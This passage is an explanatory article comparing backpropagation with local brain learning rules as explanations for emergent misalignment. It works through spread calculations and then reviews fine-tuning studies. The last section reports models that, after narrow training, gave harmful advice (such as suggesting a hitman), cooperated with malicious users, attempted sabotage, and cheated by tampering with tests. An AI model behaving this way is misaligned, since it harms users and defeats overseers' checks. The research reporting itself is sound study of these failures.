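# Whether backpropagation spreads a narrow lesson further than local synaptic plasticity

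## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, usually narrower dataset. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that fine-tuning on a single task, writing insecure code, produced a wide range of troubling behaviour unrelated to code. This effect is known as emergent misalignment. People do not seem to learn this way. Someone who gets used to cutting corners at work does not usually start giving friends dangerous advice.

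One explanation is the learning rule, the formula that determines how each connection strength changes after an experience. Language models learn by backpropagation, which adjusts connection strengths throughout a network to reduce one overall error. Synapses, the connections between neurons in a brain, seem to change mostly in response to nearby signals. On this view, a lesson learned in one domain spreads to others under backpropagation but stays in that domain under the brain's rule.

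### Networks and backpropagation

An artificial neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit has an activity, which is a number. To compute it, the unit multiplies each activity in the previous layer by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and usually passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. An input's representation is the pattern of activity it produces. Two inputs overlap when their representations are similar, for instance when they activate many of the same units.

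The loss measures how wrong the output is. The gradient gives, for each weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Strictly, backpropagation is only the method for computing the gradient, but most writers also use the word for the weight changes that follow.

A chain with one unit per layer is enough to show the method. The input is 1, the three weights are 2, 0.5 and 3, and each unit multiplies what it receives by its weight. The activities are therefore 2, 1 and 3. The target output is 2, and the loss is half the squared error.

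The output is too high by 1, so the error signal at the last unit is 1. The error signal one layer back is this value times the weight in between, or 1 × 3 = 3. One layer further back, it is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The gradient for each weight is the activity of the sending unit times the error signal at the receiving unit.

| Weight | Sending activity | Error signal at receiving unit | Gradient | Weight after a step of 0.01 |
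|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.985 |
| Second: 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.44 |
| Third: 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.99 |

With the new weights, the output falls from 3 to about 2.61. In a realistic network, each unit feeds many others, so its error signal is a weighted sum of their error signals, multiplied by the slope of its activation function.

In this example, all three weights changed to correct one mistake, but only because every sending unit was active. If the first unit had been inactive, its outgoing weight would not have changed. Each error signal came from the layer immediately ahead, so backpropagation carries information across the whole network one layer at a time.

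### Local learning rules

A local learning rule changes a connection using only signals available at that connection. The classic one comes from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that when one neuron repeatedly helps make another fire, its connection to that neuron grows stronger. *Non-Hebbian spike-timing-dependent plasticity in cerebellar circuits* credits the neurobiologist Carla Shatz with the popular version, "Neurons that fire together wire together." *Spike-Based Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Space* specifies that the change depends only on the states of the two neurons and possibly on the connection's current weight.

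In the simplest form of Hebb's rule, the change in a weight is a small constant times the sending activity times the receiving activity. For the second weight in the chain, with the same constant of 0.01, the change is 0.01 × 2 × 1 = 0.02. The weight rises from 0.5 to 0.52, whereas backpropagation lowered it to 0.44. The rule has no term for the target, and here it makes the output worse. More elaborate versions can also weaken connections. In the Bienenstock–Cooper–Munro model, for example, a synapse strengthens when the receiving neuron fires above a threshold rate and weakens when it fires below it.

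Real neurons signal in brief pulses called spikes. In the standard case, a synapse strengthens when an input arrives just before the receiving neuron fires, and weakens when the input arrives just after. Classically, the two events must fall within about 20 milliseconds of each other. *Heterosynaptic plasticity of the visuo-auditory projection requires cholecystokinin released from entorhinal cortex* points out that this does not explain how animals connect events that are seconds apart.

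Three-factor rules offer an answer, and Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, review the evidence for them. When two connected neurons are active together, the synapse acquires a temporary mark, the eligibility trace, which fades. The weight itself changes only if a further signal arrives while the mark is still there. In symbols:

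de/dt = η · f(x) · g(y) − e/τ

dw/dt = e · M

Here x is the activity of the sending neuron, y the state of the receiving one, e the trace, η the learning rate, τ the time the trace takes to fade, w the weight and M the additional signal. A negative M turns strengthening into weakening. M might stand for reward minus expected reward, carried by dopamine. Theorists call such a signal global because many synapses receive it at once, but according to *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, it does not necessarily reach all of them.

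The best-known test, by Yagishita and colleagues, used neurons in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. They released the transmitter glutamate at a synapse, triggered three spikes in the receiving neuron, and repeated the pairing ten times in about a second. They also stimulated dopamine fibres, at varying delays. After 15 trials, the synapse had grown if dopamine came during the pairing or up to a second after it. Dopamine had no effect if it came two seconds before the pairing or four seconds after it. The window is somewhat longer at cortical synapses, which He and colleagues found strengthened when noradrenaline followed within five seconds and weakened when serotonin followed within two and a half.

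Gerstner and colleagues also show that the three-factor rule becomes backpropagation if the shared signal M is replaced with a separate signal for each neuron, computed as a weighted sum of the errors in the next layer. In this framing, a dopamine-driven rule differs from backpropagation in how specific its teaching signal is.

Locality also comes in degrees. Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026), in *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, let each layer of a three-layer network use information from itself alone, from itself and the next layer, or from the whole network downstream. On a small image-classification task, a discovered rule that used information from each layer and the next reached 67% accuracy, compared with 71% for backpropagation and 63% for backpropagation with the first layer frozen. The local rule made useful changes to the first layer, which had no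 access to the target, but it reduced the error more slowly than backpropagation.

### How far the brain may approximate backpropagation

The proposed contrast would be much weaker if the brain's own rule were close to backpropagation, but exact backpropagation fits biology poorly. It requires gradient information to travel across all layers at each update, and the backward path must use the same weights as the forward path. In the chain, the error passed back through the same weights, 3 and 0.5, that had carried activity forward. A brain would need a second set of connections with matching strengths, a difficulty theorists call the weight transport problem.

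It is easier to imagine the brain approximating backpropagation than running it exactly. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated cortex in which every area has representation neurons, which carry the content, and error neurons, which carry corrections. Error neurons pass corrections between areas and to nearby representation neurons. Each synapse then changes by a local formula, the firing rate of the sending neuron times a voltage difference in the receiving one. Under idealised conditions, that voltage difference is proportional to the error signal that backpropagation would compute.

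The model matched networks trained with backpropagation on tasks of increasing depth, up to five areas, while two rival brain-like models did worse as areas were added. But it is a simulation with some convenient assumptions. Its backward connections were set up as noisy copies of the forward ones rather than learned, and its error neurons could send negative signals, which real firing rates cannot represent directly. Max and colleagues also found that networks could train well even when their weight changes pointed as much as 90 degrees away from backpropagation's. So a circuit of this kind could solve the same task without spreading the lesson in the same way.

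Recordings from living brains give partial support. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* reports that teaching signals in the dendrites, the input branches of neurons, differed according to each cell's role in the task. These signals are more specific than a uniform pulse of dopamine, but the finding does not establish that errors travel backwards through many brain areas.

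In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of a backward pass in the brain. They tested whether gradients from eight vision models predicted the brain activity of people viewing the same pictures, using high-resolution scans from eight people and magnetic recordings, which track timing more finely, from four. The gradients did predict brain activity, including some that the models' forward activity could not explain, but not in the order backpropagation would predict. If the brain ran something like backpropagation, gradient signals should appear after the forward sweep and move from the deepest layer towards the earliest. In the detailed analysis of one model, gradients from all layers matched the brain best at the same moment, together with the last step of the forward sweep. Early visual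 areas matched the gradients of deep layers, and higher areas matched those of shallow layers, roughly the reverse of the pattern for forward activity.

This counts against a straightforward layer-by-layer backward pass, at least during the viewing of still images. It is weaker evidence against error-driven learning in general, because the gradients came from objectives chosen for the models, which the brain may not share, and the recordings cannot resolve individual synapses or cortical layers. Other accounts have no backward pass, such as the one defended on the website Computational Cognitive Neuroscience, in which the neocortex learns from prediction errors that appear as changes in activity over time. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* observes that any successful rule must still move the brain's parameters in a direction that reduces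 error. The brain probably does not run textbook backpropagation, but it may well deliver corrections that are specific to individual neurons and originate some distance from them.

### The claim as four premises

The claim about backpropagation and the brain is really four claims:

1. Backpropagation changes all the weights that a network's different abilities share.
2. This is why narrow training changes behaviour in unrelated settings.
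3. Plasticity in the brain is local, sparse (few connections change at once) and gated, meaning that only some connections can be active or changeable in a given context.
4. Human lessons therefore stay in the domain where people learned them.

Each could be wrong while the others are right. Backpropagation adjusts weights all along the active paths by construction, but that doesn't prove these adjustments make a lesson spread. Thousands of small weight changes can cancel out on an unrelated input, while a change to one heavily used weight can affect almost everything. If insecure code and dangerous advice have overlapping representations inside a model, a Hebbian rule acting on the same connections might also spread the lesson from one to the other. When the Betley paper appeared in January 2026, the summary on Nature Asia still described how the behaviour spreads between tasks as unclear.

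How far a narrow lesson spreads in humans is no more settled. In the comments on *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, a LessWrong forum post, two readers relied on intuition and disagreed. One found the models' behaviour as odd as if training a child to punch doctors also made the child kick cats and trample flowers. The other replied that a child trained to punch doctors would definitely kick cats as well.

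A commenter in another forum discussion argued in more detail for confinement in brains, starting from the premise that a neuron's update depends only on signals from neurons one connection away, or a few at most. On this account, neurons gradually reach a rough balance with their neighbours in which prediction errors are small. A surprise upsets this balance locally, and the nearest neurons adjust. If the surprise keeps recurring, the next neurons adjust too, and the change slowly spreads inward. The change from a rare, unremarkable event never reaches the distant circuits behind a person's general beliefs and desires. The commenter made an exception for important events, which attention and memory can replay until the change reaches other areas.

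The main reply was that deep beliefs and desires have to come from experience somehow, and if distant circuits needed so much repetition, people should need more examples than language models do. In practice, people seem to need fewer. The commenter answered that attention brings patterns far from the senses into contact with one another, so learning can progress without waiting for the slow cascade. That may be right, but if attention lets a few experiences reshape distant circuits, it also gives a narrow lesson a way to spread.

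A more basic problem with the argument is that a signal arriving through a neighbour can still carry information from far away. Backpropagation itself works this way, layer by layer, as do the error neurons in the simulated cortex. How often a lesson is repeated also matters. Fine-tuning repeats the same kind of lesson over a whole dataset, so the fair human comparison is someone drilled in a habit for weeks, and even the forum argument predicts deep change in that person.

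### Spread as a ratio

Comparing learning rules requires a measure that does not reward a rule merely for learning less. Spread is the change in behaviour outside the trained domain divided by the change inside it:

spread = change outside ÷ change inside

In an invented example, a model gives harmful answers to 5% of medical questions and 2% of questions on other subjects before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, it gives harmful answers to 85% and 22%. Harmful answers rise by 80 percentage points inside the medical domain and 20 outside it, so the spread is 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25.

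Now suppose a local rule, given the same data, moves the medical figure by 20 points and the other by 5. The second model's spread is also 0.25. It looks four times safer on unrelated questions only because it has learned a quarter as much. This could happen in practice, since the local rules of Perin and colleagues learned more slowly than backpropagation. A fair test would train both models to the same level inside the domain, or at least report the changes both inside and outside it.

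The ratio becomes unstable when the change inside the domain is close to zero, and it depends heavily on which outside questions the tester picks. Questions about nutrition will probably show more spread from bad medical advice than questions about chess. The ratio also doesn't distinguish transfer, where learning one task helps performance on another, from interference, where learning one task harms performance on another.

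A local rule can still spread a lesson widely, because "local" describes the information a synapse uses when it changes, not the effects of that change. If a neuron takes part in many behaviours, strengthening one of its inputs can affect all of them. A broadcast signal can also increase the spread, because it acts on every synapse that still carries a trace, whether or not that synapse contributed to the result. In an example from Gerstner and colleagues, a baby grasps a bottle on the third attempt. If the traces last much longer than a second, the reward strengthens the two failed movements almost as much as the successful one. Backpropagation computes a separate correction for each unit, so it could be more selective than the local rule in such a case.

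## Calculating how far one weight update spreads under different learning rules

The spread of a single weight update can be calculated by hand in a small network. Let x be the input used for training and x′ an input from outside the trained domain. The spread is the change in the output for x′ divided by the change in the output for x. *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (He and Su, 2019) uses the absolute value of this ratio to study how a training step on one input affects a network's prediction for another.

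### One layer of connections

In the simplest case, the linear associator, input units connect directly to output units, and each output is the weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose all weights start at zero and the network sees the input x once, paired with an output of 1. Hebb's rule then changes each weight by the learning rate η times the activity of its input unit. The output for a second input x′ is now

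f(x′) = η (x · x′)

The dot product x · x′ multiplies the matching entries of the two inputs and adds the results. The textbook chapter *Learning in PDP Models* derives this formula and stresses that performance depends on how similar the patterns are, not on the properties of any one pattern.

With inputs x = (1,1,0,0) and x′ = (0,1,1,0) and a learning rate of 0.1, training on x raises the first two weights by 0.1 and leaves the others unchanged. The output for x rises by 0.2 because both changed weights receive active input. The output for x′ rises by 0.1 because only the second weight does. The spread is 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5, which equals (x · x′) ÷ (x · x).

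Gradient descent, the practice of stepping each weight against its gradient, gives the same answer here. With a target t and a loss of half the squared error, the step for each weight is

Δwⱼ = η (t − f) xⱼ

With only one layer, there is nothing to pass errors back through, so backpropagation reduces to the delta rule. This rule uses the activity of the sending unit and the error at the receiving unit, so it is local as long as the target reaches the output unit. The output for x′ changes by η (t − f)(x · x′). The error multiplies the changes for both inputs and cancels in the ratio, so the spread is again 0.5, exactly as under Hebb's rule.

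The two rules do differ over many repetitions. Under the Hebbian rule, weights keep growing with every presentation, while the delta rule stops changing them once the output is right. The delta rule can also remove cross-talk, the unwanted response to one pattern that comes from learning another, if training includes both patterns and neither is a weighted sum of the other patterns in the training set. Narrow fine-tuning usually leaves out the other patterns, so the delta rule cannot correct the cross-talk.

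The dot product can also be zero or negative. If activities are +1 or −1, the patterns (1,1,−1,−1) and (1,−1,1,−1) have a dot product of zero, so learning one doesn't change the output for the other. The opposite of the first pattern, (−1,−1,1,1), has a spread of −1, so its output moves just as far in the other direction.

### Sparse codes reduce overlap under either rule

A sparse code activates only a few units for each input. Suppose every input activates k of N units, chosen at random, and active units have an activity of 1. Each unit active for x has a k/N chance of also being active for x′, so the expected fraction of active units that the two inputs share, and therefore the expected spread in a one-layer network, is k/N.

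If each input activates 500 of 1,000 units, two inputs share 250 active units on average, and the expected spread is 50%. If each activates only 20, they share 0.4 units on average, and the expected spread is 2%. About a third of pairs in this sparse network share at least one unit, and the rest share none. A pair that shares exactly one has a spread of 5%.

Those occasional collisions matter when training is long. *Locality Sensitive Sparse Encoding for Learning World Models Online* (2024) reports that sparser features reduced interference under gradient descent, but that earlier learning still suffered badly until the features were extremely sparse, with 40 of 9,000 (about 0.4%) active.

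A threshold can stop small overlaps from having any effect. *How do neurons operate on sparse distributed representations?* (2016) calculates how often a random pattern would set off a model dendrite by accident. In one case, the dendrite has synapses from 30 of the 300 cells active in the pattern it recognises, and it responds only if at least 12 of those synapses are active. The chance of a false match is about one in a trillion. Unlike this dendrite, a linear unit would respond weakly to every small overlap.

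Sparse codes overlap less, which reduces transfer as well as interference. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017) notes that sparsity can impair generalisation and the learning of new tasks. *Episodic looking* (2026) uses a sparse hidden layer for a short-term memory, where fast learning matters more than generalisation. A fixed random projection of the input selects which hidden units may be active, so updates for one observation hardly affect the units that store another. The paper recommends this separation particularly where generalisation is not strictly required.

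Real inputs do not activate units at random, and related inputs usually share more than k/N of their active units. Even so, sparse activity would limit spread under gradient descent as well as under Hebb's rule. If the sparse codes found in some brain areas keep lessons apart, that is therefore not evidence that local learning rules do.

### Two layers, and two ways to send the error back

The rules start to differ once there is a hidden layer between input and output. Let W be the matrix of weights from the input x to the hidden layer, h = Wx the hidden activity, and w the list of weights from the hidden units to a single output. Both layers are linear, so the output is f = w · h.

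The error is δ = t − f. Under backpropagation, the error signal is δ at the output and δ wᵢ at hidden unit i.

If x′ produces the hidden activity h′, the change in the output weights moves its output by η δ (h · h′). The change in the input weights alters the activity of hidden unit i for x′ by η δ wᵢ (x · x′), and that reaches the output through wᵢ again. Adding up over the hidden units gives the sum of the squared output weights, |w|². For a small step, the total is

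change in f(x′) = η δ [ h · h′ + |w|² (x · x′) ]

The first term comes from the output weights and depends on how similar the two hidden representations are. The second comes from the input weights and depends on how similar the inputs are.

Feedback alignment avoids the weight transport problem by sending the error back through a separate set of fixed weights, b. Hidden unit i receives δ bᵢ instead of δ wᵢ, and the formula becomes

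change in f(x′) = η δ [ h · h′ + (w · b)(x · x′) ]

If b is random and the hidden layer is large, w and b are unrelated at first, so w · b is close to zero. The input weights still change, but the effects of those changes on the output nearly cancel. Feedback alignment is less local than a rule that uses a broadcast dopamine signal, because each hidden unit still gets its own version of the error. It is useful here because it differs from backpropagation only in the backward path.

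To keep the arithmetic simple, we set |w|², |x|² and |h|² to 1 and w · b to 0. The table shows the changes for two pairs of inputs, in units of η δ.

| Input overlap x · x′ | Hidden overlap h · h′ | Rule | Change for x | Change for x′ | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | Backpropagation | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.8 | Feedback alignment | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Backpropagation | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
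| 0.9 | 0.1 | Feedback alignment | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With these values, the spread under backpropagation is the average of the input overlap and the hidden overlap, while the spread under feedback alignment is the hidden overlap alone. Backpropagation therefore spreads the lesson further only when the inputs are more alike than their hidden representations.

This makes the claim about language models less obvious. A request for code and a request for medical advice have few words in common. If they share a representation deeper in the model, they resemble the pair with overlaps of 0 and 0.8, where backpropagation has half the spread of the alternative. If the model represents them separately, backpropagation could have the greater spread.

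The values in the table hold only for the first step, because w · b does not stay at zero. Feedback alignment changes the input weights so that hidden activity for x shifts in the direction of b. The output weights change in proportion to hidden activity, so they also gain a component along b. As w · b rises, the lower layer contributes more and the rule becomes more like backpropagation. If b happened to be chosen so that w · b were −0.5, the lower layer's contribution would oppose the upper layer's. The spread for the pair with overlaps of 0 and 0.8 would then be 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, meaning that the untrained input would change more than the trained one.

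### Nonlinear units keep some updates close to home

Most networks use nonlinear units, commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on positive sums and outputs zero otherwise. When a unit outputs zero for x, the gradient for its incoming weights is also zero, so a training step on x leaves those weights unchanged.

He and Su worked out the effect for a wide network with one layer of randomly weighted ReLU units, training only the weights into that layer. The spread was approximately

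(x · x′ + 1) ÷ (|x|² + 1) × (share of the units active for x that are also active for x′)

The 1s come from a constant input that every unit receives. The formula for the equivalent linear network omits the last factor. For two perpendicular inputs of length 1, the spread is 0.5 in the linear network. It is about 0.33 in the ReLU network, because two-thirds of the units active for one input are also active for the other.

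He and Su also tested trained networks on two artificial datasets whose points lay on geometric shapes, measuring how the spread of one update fell with distance along the shape. The correlation between spread and distance was −0.97 and −0.92 in ReLU networks, compared with −0.48 and −0.14 in linear networks of the same size. They named this property "local elasticity", meaning that an update affects nearby inputs more than distant ones.

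Spread also reflected distinctions that were not in the training labels. He and Su trained networks to tell one broad class, such as mammals, from another, such as vehicles, and recorded how much updates spread between pairs of mammals. Using only these values, a clustering algorithm could separate cats from dogs. It worked better when the network had some prior training than when its weights were random. A follow-up, *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (2021), found that updates start to affect related examples more than unrelated ones very early in training, long before accuracy levels off.

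All these networks learned by ordinary gradient descent, with shared weights and a single overall loss, yet one update mostly affected inputs similar to the input that produced it. This is evidence against the idea that backpropagation must spread every lesson widely, but it does not show which inputs a large language model treats as similar.

### A formula for deeper networks

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *The Influence of Learning Rule on Representation Dynamics in Wide Neural Networks*, extend the two-layer calculation to any depth and to several learning rules. Their effective neural tangent kernel, K(x′, x), describes how much a small training step on x changes the output for x′:

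K(x′, x) = sum over layers of (activity overlap in the layer) × (gradient alignment in the next layer)

The spread is K(x′, x) divided by K(x, x). Activity overlap is the dot product of a layer's activity patterns for x and x′, divided by the number of units in the layer. Gradient alignment compares two lists with one number for each unit in the next layer. The first list is the true gradient for x′, which gives, for each unit, how much the output for x′ would change if that unit's total input rose slightly. The second is the teaching signal the rule sends to those units during training on x. For the output weights, the alignment is 1.

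The learning rule affects the calculation only through the teaching signal, because activity overlap and the true gradient depend only on the network's current state. In the two-layer example, the lower layer contributes (x · x′)(w · b), and backpropagation is the special case where b = w.

Under gradient descent, K(x′, x) and K(x, x′) are equal, so a step on medical questions would change answers about code as much as a step on code questions would change answers about medicine, given the same error and step size. Other learning rules don't necessarily have this symmetry.

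### What five learning rules do

Bordelon and Pehlevan apply the formula to gradient descent and four alternatives:

- Feedback alignment sends errors back layer by layer through fixed weights. They let these weights have a correlation ρ with the initial forward weights, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).
- Direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to every hidden layer through fixed random weights.
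- Error-modulated Hebb changes a hidden connection in proportion to the activity of both units times the squared output error. It resembles a three-factor rule, with the error as a broadcast signal.
- Gated linear networks have fixed gates, set by the input, that decide which units pass on their signals. The weights still learn from exact gradients.

In every case, the final layer learns by the delta rule. Even the "Hebbian" network therefore has an error-correcting output.

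The results are simplest at the start of training, or when the hidden representations barely move during training. Under gradient descent, every layer contributes to the kernel. Under feedback alignment, each step back towards the input multiplies a layer's contribution by another ρ. With three hidden layers and ρ = 0.5, the four layers of weights, from output to input, contribute 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 times what they would under gradient descent. With ρ = 0, and under direct feedback alignment and error-modulated Hebb, only overlap in the last hidden layer contributes. In a gated linear network, the kernel is the overlap of the inputs multiplied by the overlap of the gates in each layer.

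The next table compares these formulas numerically, assuming one very wide hidden layer with random weights, ReLU units (or gates that are open half the time) and two inputs of equal length.

| Learning rule | Spread, inputs at 90° | Spread, inputs at 60° |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Feedback alignment, ρ = 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Feedback alignment, ρ = 0 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Direct feedback alignment | 0.32 | 0.61 |
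| Error-modulated Hebb | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Gated linear network | 0 | 0.33 |

In this setting, backpropagation spreads a lesson less far than the rules with a less exact error signal. Adding a second hidden layer doesn't reverse this order. At 90°, the spread is about 0.23 under gradient descent and 0.49 under the rules that depend only on the last hidden layer. Bordelon and Pehlevan describe the same pattern in their kernels, which peak more sharply around identical inputs when ρ is larger.

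The explanation is the same as in the two-layer example. Random ReLU units make representations more alike than the inputs were, because their activity is never negative. Inputs at 90° have no overlap, but their hidden patterns have an overlap of 0.32. Under gradient descent, the lower layer brings the average down. If a trained network has learned to pull similar inputs apart, the order could reverse, as it did for the pair with overlaps of 0.9 and 0.1.

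The gated linear network, which uses exact gradients, has the smallest spread in the table. Its gates confine the lesson without any change to how errors travel. This supports the part of the claim about gating, but not the part about local learning rules.

#### When the representations change

Training usually alters the hidden representations, which also changes the kernel. Bordelon and Pehlevan call this the rich regime. In simulations with direct feedback alignment, a network that changed its representations more also brought its teaching signals closer to the true gradients. Its final kernel grouped the training examples by class, so an update on one example had more effect on others with the same label.

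Bordelon and Pehlevan's two-layer linear model has an exact solution, in which the strength of representation change and the size of the target matter only through their product. If that product is 1.5 and the feedback weights start out unrelated to the forward weights, gradient alignment rises from 0 to 0.5 by the end of training under feedback alignment. The hidden layer's overlap in the direction of the correct answers rises from 1 to 2, compared with 1 to 1.8 under backpropagation. Feedback alignment therefore changes the representation slightly more at this value, but backpropagation changes it more when the product is much larger. They found it counterintuitive that networks with a smaller initial correlation between feedback and forward weights (ρ) changed their representations more.

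In the two-layer model, error-modulated Hebb instead strengthened the hidden representations without aligning them with the task, and most of the useful learning happened in the last layer. Gated linear networks had dynamics comparable to those of gradient descent.

A learning rule can therefore affect spread in two ways. It determines the teaching signal for the current step, and over many steps it shapes the representations that later steps act on. Switching an existing language model to another rule just for fine-tuning would test the first effect, because backpropagation would already have shaped its representations.

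#### Limits of the calculation

The theory is exact only for infinitely wide networks trained in very small steps. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that the error shrinks as networks get wider, and that corrections for finite width are larger in deep networks with a small ρ. They checked their predictions on small problems, including a comparison of the rules on ten random inputs in a network with 2,000 hidden units. They implemented the theory only for plain layered networks, not for the attention layers of a language model, and they left open how well the different rules generalise.

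The formula also assumes that each weight change uses the activity from the ordinary forward pass. Some local rules don't do this. In prospective configuration, for example, activity first settles into a state closer to the target, and then the weights change.

Fine-tuning consists of many updates, and the kernel can change after each one, so an early measurement of spread does not reliably predict the final behaviour. Researchers can track these changes numerically, but Bordelon and Pehlevan note that this is computationally demanding for large datasets and long training.

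### Abrupt forgetting under a Hebbian rule

Small updates can also add up to a sudden change in behaviour even when the rule is local, as in Hopfield networks. In these networks, every neuron connects to every other and memories are stable patterns of activity. Given a partial or noisy cue, the network settles into one of these patterns. The set of cues that lead to a pattern is called its basin.

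*Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (Essex, Janson and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated network of 81 neurons with 3,240 distinct connections. Each weight moved gradually towards a value set by the activity of the two neurons it joined, so the rule was Hebbian with some decay. The simulation presented six random patterns in turn, each for 12 time units, and repeated the cycle until time 6,000. By then the network had separate memories of four patterns and a blended memory of the other two.

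A different set of patterns came next. One of the old memories was still there at time 6,060 but disappeared at about 6,065, during only the sixth presentation from the new set. As the weights changed, the memory's stable pattern drifted towards an unstable one until the two met and vanished, an event known as a saddle-node bifurcation. The weights changed smoothly throughout, but the loss was sudden because the number of memories can only change in whole steps.

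The networks also forgot without any change of task. One of the first six patterns had its own memory at time 500, but by time 2,000 it had merged with three others. In a network of three neurons, where Essex and colleagues could map every possible combination of weights, two memories appeared at about time 48, vanished at about 52 and came back in different positions at about 79. The outcome depended heavily on the data. With another set of six random patterns, the 81-neuron network learned all six.

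Random patterns of this kind have an average dot product of zero, although any two will usually overlap slightly by chance. Interference between patterns probably isn't the only cause of the loss, because the rule also makes unused weights decay. With Essex and colleagues' settings, old weights would lose about a fifth of their strength in 65 time units even if the new patterns had no effect on them. The network is dense, with every neuron taking part in every memory, and it has no gates, so it is a poor model of a brain with sparse, gated activity. But it does show that a local rule alone doesn't protect what a network has already learned.

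## Measuring how far narrow fine-tuning spreads in language models

Commercial language models are too large for the hand calculations above, so researchers measure spread from behaviour. They fine-tune a model on one narrow task, ask it questions about other subjects and count the harmful answers.

### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with code that contained an unmentioned security flaw. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and sampled answers to each. An ordinary copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (how safe and ethical it was) and for coherence. Under the usual cut-offs, set out in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), an answer counts as misaligned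 if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

After fine-tuning, 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none before. One answer suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a hitman. In the team's original 2025 paper, the rate was only about 6% on a separate set of 48 preregistered questions.

The model rarely wrote insecure code before fine-tuning but did so more than 80% of the time afterwards. Its spread was therefore roughly 0.25 on the eight questions and 0.08 on the 48.

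The rate also depends on the model and on when in training it is tested. Betley and colleagues found almost no effect in weaker models and a rate of about 50% in GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. They also tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba, every ten steps during training. Before step 40, models trained on secure and insecure code already differed in the code they wrote, but their tendency to give misaligned answers diverged only after that, so an early test would have found little spread.

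### Controls for the content and purpose of the code

Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce similar misbehaviour, so training on code in general was not the cause. A general willingness to obey harmful requests was not the cause either, because the insecure-code models typically still refused such requests, and models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned to comply with them did not become broadly misaligned.

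The most informative control used the same insecure code but had the user request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Fine-tuning on this data also did not produce similar misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent implied by the training data as well as the code.

Later tests suggest that this control can also produce some misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the educational data. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when they wrapped the questions in classroom wording like that of the training data. GPT-4o, which had passed the original control, reached only 0.3% with the classroom wording. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without it.

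*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found no benefit from the educational framing. After 180 training steps, three runs on educational data averaged 6.0% misaligned answers, compared with 2.9% for three runs on ordinary insecure code. The uncertainty intervals were wide and overlapped, so this does not show that the educational data was worse. But a stated good purpose does not reliably prevent spread, and in some models it may only limit the misbehaviour to a context that the standard questions don't cover.

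### Bad advice and reinforcement learning

The effect also occurs outside code. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports led to misalignment rates of up to 40%.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, ran a more systematic test at OpenAI. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of the domains, but not after training on correct ones. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones.

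Fine-tuning may undo a model's safety training, but this cannot fully explain the misalignment, because Wang and colleagues found similar misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, which had learned only to predict text.

Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and a grader rewards some of them. They trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and this model too became misaligned in several domains. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than a written example of bad behaviour. The researchers infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

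#### Misalignment after reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model can also learn to cheat even when no one rewards wrong answers on purpose. This is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program.

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's real training process, where it learned to cheat. The model then also cooperated with malicious users and attempted sabotage. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in chat, but it remained misaligned in other kinds of tasks.

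*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced the spread of misalignment from reward hacking in a simple open-source environment. Misalignment rose when the model learned to cheat, and training in environments robust to cheating reduced it. But Wang and colleagues saw no broad misalignment after reward hacking on real coding tasks, although deception and sabotage of oversight increased. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), likewise says that low-stakes cheating leads to broader misbehaviour in some cases.

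### Weird generalization from harmless facts

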